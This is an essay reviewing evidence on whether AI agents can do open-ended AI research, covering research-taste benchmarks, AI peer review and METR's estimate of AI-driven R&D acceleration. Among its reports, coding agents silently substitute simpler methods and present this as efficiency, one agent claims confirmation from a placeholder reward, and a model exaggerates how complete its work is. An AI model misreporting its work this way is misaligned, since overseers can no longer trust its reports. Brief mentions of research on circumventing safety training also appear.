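The results also partly fit the reliability hypothesis, because an early mistake spoiled all the work that came after it, as in the compounding model. But two AI models made much the same mistake on different projects, so it was not the occasional slip that the compounding model describes. A more accurate critic would not have helped either, because the mistake was noticed and the agents failed to repair it.

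The study's coauthors disagree about why repair failed. Some think the agents lacked creativity. Others blame "epistemic lock-in", meaning that the agents had settled on a view and could no longer make productive use of evidence against it. Lock-in would resemble the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in simpler tasks, where a model's earlier errors made further errors more likely. Handing the question, the reviews and the remaining money to a fresh agent that had not worked on the old approach might fix it. The agents could have done this themselves by starting a subagent with an empty record, but they rarely did. If fresh agents given the same reviews wrote much better papers, that would be evidence for lock-in. If their papers were of similar quality, the models probably lack an ability that neither a better critic nor a lower error rate would supply.

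The assignment may also have contributed, because the agents had to produce a paper and could not instead report that they had failed to answer the question. An agent whose ideas have all failed can comply in an obvious way by writing a paper about a negative result.

### How much two rejections can show

Two papers are a small sample. An agent with a 30% chance of writing an acceptable paper, the collaborators' median estimate, would fail twice in a row 49% of the time. An agent with an 80% chance would fail twice only 4% of the time. The grades therefore make a very capable agent unlikely, but not a moderately capable one. The logs are stronger evidence than the grades, because the same failures appeared in both main runs, two pilot runs and the repeat with Codex.

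The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in a different way. Either fact could have made them harsher. One member of the core team, Stephan Rabanser, both co-wrote the TabPFN paper and reviewed the agents' work. The team published the reviews and has released most of the material behind them, so other experts can check whether the objections are fair.

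The researchers also had expectations of their own. They acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for their position on recursive self-improvement, which is that they think runaway progress soon is unlikely. They recruited coauthors with other views and want people who disagree with them on the core team next time. Their expectations matter most when someone reads the logs and has to decide whether an agent lacked judgment or was merely careless.

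The study had no human comparison group working to the same deadline. The original authors took much longer and used far more computing, and a good doctoral student with six days might also have earned a "reject". The researchers reply that the agents had to answer only one question from each paper, had a computing budget based on the authors' estimates, and left much of their money unspent. That is a fair answer about resources, but it doesn't establish how well a person would have done in a week.

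The scaffold may have caused some of the failures. A reader of the essay argued that keeping track of goals, budgeting time and deciding when to stop exploring look like functions of the scaffold more than of the model. The OpenClaw bug also forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the personas run, and the agent lost part of its working record each time. After the pilot runs, the team asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold, and it made sweeping changes based on a single example, the same mistake the research agents made with their experiments. Letting the model reason for longer did help. The pilot agents, which ran without reasoning, skimmed the literature and returned papers too poor to send to the graders.

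Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study. The team could not use Fable 5 as a researcher because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The team plans to repeat the test regularly, cover more papers, and include Fable 5 and Opus 5.

### An earlier attempt, with more drift

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper with older models. Six modules running Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ideas, planned experiments, judged the output and outlined the paper, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 wrote and ran the code. The system generated ideas by combining pairs of published papers. Trehan and Chopra chose four after asking the source papers' authors whether the ideas were good and feasible.

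Three projects failed. A main cause in each was what Trehan and Chopra call implementation drift, the gradual replacement of a planned method with a simpler one. One project was meant to combine two published techniques for planning inside a learned model of an environment. When training hit time limits with 1% of the steps complete, the coding agent switched to a simpler standard method and described the change as more efficient. In another, a single error in building a comparison method led the agent to make one simplification after another instead of finding the bug. Agents also installed outdated software despite instructions to look for the newest version, and as projects grew they forgot settings they had already fixed.

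These are mostly reliability failures, but not random ones. The agents tended to fall back on whatever was easiest or most familiar. They kept drifting in that same direction, so rerunning a project might well have produced the same drift.

Some failures of evaluation were so crude that almost any check would have caught them. One agent claimed to have confirmed its hypothesis even though the reward signal in its experiment was only a placeholder. In another case, the comparison method scored less than a tenth of its published result, and the agent should have realized that something was broken. Recognizing these problems takes no research taste, and Trehan and Chopra list weak scientific taste as a main cause of only one of the three failures.

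The fourth project, on detecting attempts to get around a model's safety training, produced a paper that was accepted by a conference for AI-written research. Its main finding was negative, like the TabPFN agent's, but the reviewers thought the evidence was careful. A negative result can be a contribution if the experiments are strong enough to support it.

Trehan and Chopra reduced the drift by separating writing code from running it, keeping settings in a file that every task referred to, and making the agent write a log at the end of each session. Such measures seem to help less with judgment. In pilot runs by Kirgis and colleagues, agents explored too little. The researchers then told them to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent rated the exploration as sufficient, but the agents still committed too early.

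The models of 2025 often failed to build the experiment they had planned. About a year later, Opus 4.8 built its experiments but chose the wrong ones. This suggests that drift has decreased faster than poor judgment, though the comparison is loose because the projects differed and Trehan and Chopra deliberately kept their scaffold simple. Judgment may have improved more slowly because published work contains little about it. Trehan and Chopra quote two mathematicians, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who found GPT-5 Pro too confident in existing methods. This didn't surprise the mathematicians, since papers rarely explain why the obvious strategy fails.

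### Newer models on real work

Epoch AI has tested more recent models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Staff grade the results by the standards they apply to one another's work. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

None of the six models passed Hong's November round. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score roughly the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center.

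A model can average 82% and never produce acceptable work. If a report has ten requirements and the model meets each one 82% of the time, independently, it meets all ten only 14% of the time. Low reliability could therefore explain the failures. But the faults that Epoch AI's staff describe in the research tasks look more like poor judgment. The models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better human work. This may explain some of the other faults, since a model that overrates its first attempt is less likely to make another.

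Sunlight is an open-ended METR task in which an agent investigates a question and writes a report. METR used it to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, alongside a scored speedrun task and a test of conceptual reasoning, and the results appear in Anthropic's system card for the model. Mythos 5.1 generally did better than public models on all three tasks, and markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 on the speedrun. It was still below expert level on Sunlight and the reasoning test, which demanded the most judgment. An Anthropic researcher whom METR interviewed had a similar impression of the model. METR attributes the gap to foresight, prediction and the ability to create one's own feedback, skills that METR groups under "researcher judgement".

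The same model did both the scored and the open-ended work, so a general lack of ability can't explain the difference in results. However, METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models on tasks similar to the speedrun. If so, the speedrun result exaggerates the contrast. METR's account also doesn't describe how the Sunlight reports fell short, so some of the failures could have been ordinary mistakes.

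Models may be improving at finding ideas while their judgment of those ideas stays weak. The online summary *METR* reports that Claude Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning task, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Finding and testing those insights would have taken an experienced engineer several days to a week. The summary also lists weaknesses, including poor judgment of idea quality, too little testing of hypotheses and overconfident conclusions. These closely match the problems in the logs of the shadow evaluations.

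In another open-ended task in METR's November update, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers, who design such evaluations for a living, considered none of the models' designs useful. The report doesn't give their reasons, but designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth measuring, so a failure of judgment seems more likely than drift.

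Anthropic's staff, who used Mythos 5.1 in their daily work before its release, describe a different mix of problems from METR's. Anthropic says the model often states guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerates how complete its work is, or ignores key instructions. It sometimes keeps repeating an action that isn't working, and it occasionally destroys its own work. Most of these are failures of reliability that a careful check could catch. The staff also saw some strategic mistakes, and they didn't think the model was close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Their findings may differ from METR's because the work was different. A researcher who gives an agent a well-chosen task has already supplied much of the judgment, so the remaining errors are mostly in execution.

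## How well AI systems judge research

If AI systems could judge research as well as experienced researchers, they could choose their own tasks and supply the reward in training, and evaluation would largely stop being a limit. Several groups have tested how well models judge research by asking them to rank proposals, predict results, design experiments or review papers. Models come closest to experts on judgments that an experiment can quickly check.

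### Choosing between two proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models agree with experts about which of two AI safety proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only labels in which the researchers reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that a human researcher would agree with these labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time.

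The test is too small to show whether Fable 5 judges proposals better than chance. Random guessing on 92 pairs would do as well about 4% of the time, and the best of ten random guessers would do so about a third of the time. The evidence that Fable 5 is worse than the researchers is much stronger, because a judge that truly agreed with the labels 77% of the time would almost never score as low as 60%.

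The labels are also opinions, since nobody carried out the proposals to find out which were better. Suppose that one proposal in each pair is better, and that the labels and an individual researcher are each right with probability a, independently. They then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². An agreement rate of 0.77 gives a = 0.87, so a perfect judge would score only 87%, and Fable 5's score would mean it picks the better proposal 64% of the time. If safety researchers favor the same fashionable ideas, their agreement overstates their accuracy, and a model with better judgment could lose points for disagreeing with them.

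Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November 2026 with newer models. Two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. A below-chance score can be bad luck, because random guessing would score under 45% on 92 pairs about one time in six. But if a model stayed well below 50% on many more pairs, it would have to be detecting real differences between the proposals and choosing the ones experts dislike. For example, it might favor ambitious or thorough-looking plans that experts think won't work. Reversing its answers could then produce a useful judge. Flaws in the test can also lower a score, for instance if it counts missing or unreadable answers as wrong.

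The rerun doesn't show that judgment has got worse. Even a fall from 60% to 48% would be only about 1.6 standard errors if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. By the same formula that gives the number of training runs needed for a fair comparison, a benchmark of 92 pairs can reliably detect a difference between two models only if it is at least about 20 percentage points, which is more than the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers. Comparing the two models' answers on each pair would help somewhat, but a benchmark of this size could still miss a year of steady improvement.

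### Predicting which idea will work

A prediction about which of two ideas will score higher in an experiment can be checked against the result instead of people's opinions. Jiaxin Wen, Chenglei Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of ideas from published papers along with their benchmark results. They trained GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 pairs, gave it a tool for finding related papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs published after the model's training data ended. It picked the higher-scoring idea 77% of the time. OpenAI's o3, without this training, did no better than chance even with the same search tool.

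On pairs of ideas from language research, the trained system was right 64.4% of the time and human experts 48.9%, which is no better than chance. This is some evidence against the evaluation hypothesis, which requires people to be better than agents at the judgments that are hard to check. But the experts were judging short descriptions of other people's ideas, whereas a researcher choosing a project usually knows the problem well and can run a small test first.

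The study also suggests that o3 was held back partly by a lack of training on outcomes. The trained system's accuracy was 63.6% on unpublished ideas, including some from an AI system. Published ideas are the ones researchers thought worth finishing, so some loss of accuracy on other ideas is unsurprising.

More recently, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, showed models 1,173 descriptions of machine-learning experiments, along with earlier scores from the same project, and asked them to predict the next score. They divided each error by the amount that scores in that project usually changed from one experiment to the next. Predicting no change gave an average error of 0.61. Repeating some of the experiments showed that random variation alone would leave an error of at least 0.21.

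The best models have closed about half the gap between those two figures. The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate that models will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030. Better prediction matters because an agent that can predict a result doesn't need to use compute to find it out.

### Designing experiments on a fixed problem

The main test in TasteVal, which is unrelated to TASTE, measures whether models choose good experiments and learn from them. It has eight unpublished problems in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a separate agent running Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code, runs it on one H100 chip and reports the result. Because the same agent writes the code for every model, differences in score should mostly reflect how well the models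 choose and interpret experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits of 40 chip-hours and five days. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the human baseline. The models' scores are averages over six attempts, so the comparison somewhat favours the humans.

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the compute the expert needed to reach a score divided by the compute the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts'.

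On this evidence, the best models can now match or beat experts at choosing experiments when somebody has set the problem and a program scores the answers. The experts kept one advantage in interpreting results. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest people used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any one-run gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. Agents did measure this variation in most of Prime Intellect's speedrun attempts, perhaps because the strict rule for claiming records prompted them to.

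Models may also benefit from thinking for longer between experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn stopped Claude Opus 5.0 from sitting idle while an experiment ran, unless it had already written 200,000 tokens. Under this rule, the model often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for cancelling a run. Its compute efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, although the confidence interval includes zero.

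An AI labeller sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a component new to the literature. It found none among the experts' submissions either, so these problems may not require new ideas, or 40 hours on one chip may be too little to develop them.

A smaller experiment gives the best clue to how much models depend on the score. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the practice scores on four of the problems. The models knew that someone would score their work but had to build their own measure of progress.

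| Compute multiplier on four problems | With the score | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Newer model relative to older | 8 times | 9.5 times |

Hiding the score roughly halved the multiplier, but the newer model's advantage over the older one was about as large as before. Opus 5.0 often built its tests from public data chosen to resemble the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on training data it had set aside, and the resulting scores often predicted the real ones poorly. So the newer model also seems better at constructing a measure of progress. With only four problems, the drop in each model's multiplier is not statistically significant. The experts also had the score, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done without it.

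### Deciding what is worth studying

TasteVal does not test how well models choose research problems, and the evidence on that is less favourable to them. The evaluation-design task in METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, comes close to testing it. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. However, METR describes newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on the task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

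Both can be true if the bar is set at competent work. A design might be clear and feasible but measure something that METR already measures, or that nobody needs to know. The more cautious reading is therefore that models roughly meet the minimum standard for a proposal but have not yet produced one an expert would want to use.

In another judgment task from the update, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) included a similar task in its September tests of Opus 5.5. The task, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, uses a dataset of arguments that people have rated. Like TASTE, this kind of test can't easily distinguish a model that judges badly from one that disagrees with the raters for good reasons.

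Political scientists have found a similar gap between models' ability to design a study and their ability to choose its question. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with the published work of a leading researcher in their field. The newest models designed better studies than the researcher did but mostly failed to pick better questions. Most human researchers would presumably fail to meet that high standard too.

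*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from six models with what whole research communities in four areas published in 2026. The models were given the literature available in 2025. They matched the communities in broad direction but fell far behind in their concrete approaches and in the expected success of their ideas. This kind of test would count an excellent idea that nobody else had as a miss, so it measures how well a model anticipates researchers more than whether it could improve on them.

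### Reviewing finished papers

People judge finished papers inconsistently, even though having the results should make a paper easier to judge than a proposal. In 2014 the organizers of the NeurIPS conference sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. In a 2021 repeat with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23%, and one committee would have rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

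These rates are worse than they sound because the 2014 committees accepted only about 22.5% of papers. Two committees choosing papers at random at that rate would have disagreed on just 35%. A reviewer who rejected everything would have agreed with either committee about 77% of the time, more often than the committees agreed with each other. Agreement with conference decisions is therefore weak evidence that an AI reviewer judges papers well.

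Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later checked how often other researchers had cited the papers. The reviewers' quality scores had no correlation with citations among accepted papers, but some correlation among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Reviewers seem better at recognizing weak papers than at picking out the best ones. This limitation matters less when most of the work being judged is bad, because the main benefit then comes from rejecting bad work reliably.

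AI reviewers can find many of the same faults as people. *Can Large Language Models Provide Useful Feedback on Research Papers?* (Liang et al., 2023) compared GPT-4's comments with those of human reviewers. For papers submitted to ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, 39% of GPT-4's points matched one made by a given human reviewer, compared with a 35% overlap between two human reviewers. But GPT-4 commented on novelty only about a tenth as often as people did. The agents that reviewed their own papers in the shadow evaluations had a related weakness. They listed the right objections but didn't recognize which were fatal.

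AI judges also tend to favour their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 rated its own summaries above those of other models and of people, even where human readers thought them equally good. Training models to recognize their own text more accurately strengthened the preference. This would matter in a laboratory where copies of one model wrote the research and decided what to keep. It probably matters less on TASTE, where the same model wrote both proposals in each pair.

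### AI-written papers in peer review

Human reviewers are inconsistent, so a paper's acceptance is also limited evidence about its author. In 2025 the company Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist-v2 system to an ICLR workshop, with the organizers' consent. One scored high enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Sakana AI noted that workshops accept 60% to 70% of submissions, compared with 20% to 30% at the main conference. It judged that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard.

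One success in three attempts is weak evidence that a system can reliably write papers that pass even a workshop's review. If each paper had only a 25% chance of passing, there would still be a 58% chance that at least one of the three passed. People had also chosen which three papers to submit. A company that generated a hundred papers and submitted the most promising could expect some acceptances even if its system did not reliably do good research.

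Later in 2025, the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics accepted a paper by Intology's system, Zochi. This result is harder for sceptics to dismiss because the conference is much more selective than a workshop. The paper described a method for getting around a model's safety training over several turns of conversation, and the method's success was easy to measure. An AI system can therefore produce a publishable result on this kind of problem, but we can't tell how often without knowing how many attempts failed. Trehan and Chopra did report their failures, and only one of their four projects led to an accepted paper.

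An acceptance rate over a large, unselected set of submissions would be more informative, but it would still mostly measure whether papers are sound and well presented. Reviewers rarely consider whether the author should have worked on something else.

### Will judgment catch up?

Judgment may lag in these results because developers can't easily train it. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify. The models in Wang's rerun were newer than Fable 5 but did no better on TASTE. If this explanation is right, models could keep improving at scored work for years while people still choose the problems.

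The other explanation is that judgment lags for now but will improve as general ability does. TasteVal provides the only detailed trend. The compute multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since (95% interval: 1.7 to 5 months). At the recent pace, the half of the multiplier that models lose when the score is hidden equals only about three months of progress. METR's grades for evaluation design also improved over the past year, but they consist of two verbal descriptions, which aren't enough to calculate a rate.

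The three-month figure can overstate progress, because the models' final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The compute multiplier can grow much faster than final scores because progress on a problem slows as a run goes on. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of their final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that takes 40 hours to reach that 95% has a multiplier of only 0.5, although its result is nearly as good. If it reached the expert's full score in the same 40 hours, its multiplier would double to 1, but its score would rise by only about 5%.

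For experiments on a fixed problem, the second explanation now looks stronger. Models have improved quickly, they kept most of that improvement when the score was hidden, and training on past results raised one judge's accuracy from chance to above that of experts. For the choice of problems, the evidence doesn't yet favour either explanation. TASTE is too small to detect a trend, and *IdeaTaste* and Hall and Myers's benchmark each compare models with people at only one point in time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

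Cheap agents could make it affordable to carry out both proposals in a pair instead of asking experts which they prefer. An Opus 5.5 run on TasteVal cost $282. At that price, carrying out both proposals in 100 pairs of small projects would cost about $56,000. The outcomes would test research taste and could help train it, provided the agents executed both projects well enough for a fair comparison. This would work only for projects whose value becomes clear within days. A model trained on them might still be a poor judge of which programme deserves a year of work, and testing that would take about a year.

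## The pace of AI progress and what forecasters infer from it

In autumn 2026 METR looked for evidence that AI was speeding up AI progress inside Anthropic, and concluded that it has probably caused a large speedup. If METR is right, neither the difficulty of evaluation nor the unreliability of agents is severe enough to stop agents from being very useful. People might still be indispensable for the parts of research that agents do badly.

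### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work at the company by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main conclusion that Anthropic is likely improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

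The main measurement METR could publish uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

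METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Readers can't check most of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

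Anthropic's own private estimate was similar, though. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company said in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. An unpublished version of the report gave a central estimate just under two, and the company thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

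*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) quotes METR as finding "no foreseeable bottlenecks" to further acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the finding as no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The claim covers only that year and what METR could foresee, and the details of the bottlenecks METR examined are redacted. But Bot Mutiny also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

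### Objections to the trend line

One objection is that Anthropic's speedup may be the same one OpenAI had in 2024. In a comment on the METR report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a forum thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist points out that the industry's best scores on the ordinary index also began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. That change came almost entirely from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speedup, because agents were too weak then. On this reading, each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, and Anthropic did so later.

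This would help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when all developers are included, since much of OpenAI's speedup would already be in the baseline. METR accepts part of the argument, since it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025 and applies its 80% only to the current pace. But if the pace has been steady since October 2025, as a single trend line implies, those other factors must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. That is possible but would be a convenient coincidence. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI is now the main cause.

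Forecasters also disagree about the shape of the curve. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fitted the published scores with a one-time jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Allowing ten weeks for the new model to affect research raised the slope to 1.69 times the earlier one. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of the jump, suggested that Anthropic might have used an unusual amount of compute for that model or tuned it to internal benchmarks. If so, progress could slow again.

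Scores from unreleased models make it harder to defend the view that AI progress jumped once without also speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace, but says this argument fails once the internal models are included. dprkay agrees that there was more than a jump, and guesses that progress is now at about double the earlier pace, but was nearer 1.5 times that pace for much of 2026.

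People may have contributed more than the 80% figure implies. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Another preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, labelled only as a non-AI factor. These objections would lower the estimate of AI's contribution, perhaps considerably, but only nostalgebraist's would remove most of it.

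Later in November, METR examined another acceleration at OpenAI, in pretraining loss. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objects that publicly known facts largely explain it. The acceleration began around March 2026 with a model called Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had also failed to scale up pretraining during those years. Saved-up human research and unused room to scale could therefore produce a sudden improvement without much help from agents. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but considers it the default unless another explanation proves better.

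### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a three-step argument that if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The first step separates algorithms from hardware. Cotra measures capabilities by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add. Let a be the share of past growth that came from algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, an overall speedup of x requires algorithmic gains to arrive m times as fast, where

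m = 1 + (x − 1)/a

If AI progress doubles in speed while inputs other than algorithms keep growing at their past rate, algorithmic progress must have sped up 3 times if algorithms supplied half of past growth, or 2.5 times if they supplied two thirds. Cotra gives roughly this range, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the overall speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The second step separates researchers from their experiments. New algorithms require both labour L and experiment compute K. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that depends on two inputs:

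research output = L^α × K^(1−α)

α is one half when the inputs are equally important. If experiment compute stays on its old path, labour has to grow by the square of the speedup in algorithms, so a speedup of 2 requires 4 times as much labour and a speedup of 3 requires 9 times as much.

The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so each further one takes more work. Hiring used to offset this, but hiring hasn't accelerated. AI therefore has to help more and more just to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months at that pace, labour would need to be sped up by a factor of perhaps 10.

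The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Scores on the index rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute.
- Training compute and experiment compute have both kept to their earlier growth.
- AI caused the extra progress, rather than hiring or an unusually productive new method.
- Labour and experiment compute can partly replace each other and matter equally.
- Ideas have been getting harder to find at about the rate that growth in staff and compute used to offset.

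The table varies two of these: the size of the speedup AI caused and the relative importance of labour. It assumes that algorithms accounted for half of past growth, and it leaves out the third step.

| Overall speedup from AI | Speedup of algorithms | Labour speedup if labour matters twice as much as compute | If they matter equally | If compute matters twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
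| 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 5.2 | 9 | 27 |

So the low end of METR's range would need labour to go only two to four times as fast. The more experiment compute matters, the more AI must have sped up labour to double the pace. Anyone who thinks compute is the real constraint on research, but finds the 27-fold speedup in the last column absurd, should therefore doubt that AI caused the doubling.

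Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speedup from internal models. Staff reports have overstated the speedup before. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold speedup very unlikely. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, cite an estimate by Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt of a 1.7-fold speedup for AI research labour as a whole. If staff now overstate their speedup by the same factor (4/1.7), 12 becomes about 5, which is within Cotra's range of 4 to 9.

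Cotra compares this kind of tenfold speedup to a "time warp bubble" in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside, so they think, talk to colleagues and do everything else ten times faster. This is different from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in one another's way.

A ninefold speedup in labour is hard to reconcile with how much work people still lead. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August. Even if that 26% had taken no time, the other 74% would have to go 6.7 times as fast for all labour to go nine times as fast. Either agents greatly speed up the work that people lead, or the ninefold figure is too high.

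### People supply the judgment, agents supply the work

Agents could help that much without being able to do research alone. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours on a project, with four hours for choosing the question and interpreting the result and 36 for building and running the experiment. If agents take over the 36 hours, the researcher can direct ten projects in the time one used to take. If reviewing the agents' work adds two hours per project, the researcher can direct between six and seven.

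The agents don't have to be very reliable for this to work. If half their attempts fail and the researcher needs half an hour to recognize a failure, each finished project takes 6.5 hours of the researcher's attention instead of six. If recognizing a failure takes four hours, each finished project takes ten, and the speedup falls from about 6 to 4. Unreliability therefore reduces the speedup more when the agents' work is harder to evaluate.

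The division of labour in the example resembles the one in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, where engineers direct and review code instead of typing it. In the second quarter of 2026, each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code per day as before, which Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". This division of labour also fits METR's finding that AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own, and it explains how agents can be very valuable while, at OpenAI, they still fail more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

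Amdahl's law limits this kind of speedup, to tenfold in the example. The gains would probably shrink before that point, because a researcher who used to pursue only the best of ten ideas would now also pursue the nine weaker ones. Ten projects would also require about ten times as much experiment compute as one.

Cotra considers the opposite outcome a reasonable default. Better models speed up research, which produces better models sooner, and naively extrapolating that loop gives superintelligence within a year. In the example, agents would have to take over the four hours as well. They might, since models have improved quickly at choosing experiments on a fixed problem. But a faster rise in AECI isn't evidence that they will. METR's conclusion covers well-specified tasks, where developers get clear feedback, so a company's AECI could rise twice as fast while its models' judgment of open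 questions improved slowly.

### A forecast with a separate term for taste

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is unusual in modelling coding skill and research taste separately. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would lay off all its human software engineers to keep using for coding. The group's model originally used METR's time horizon to estimate when this milestone would arrive. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. He also estimated that horizons were doubling every four months. At that rate, the lower requirement brings the date forward by about six months.

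If reliability on real work is the harder limit, this part of the forecast is too early. Naam found that benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI, a gap of about five doublings. If the milestone depends on the shorter internal horizon, it would come about 20 months later than forecast. The delay would be longer if, as Naam argues, the internal horizon is also growing more slowly.

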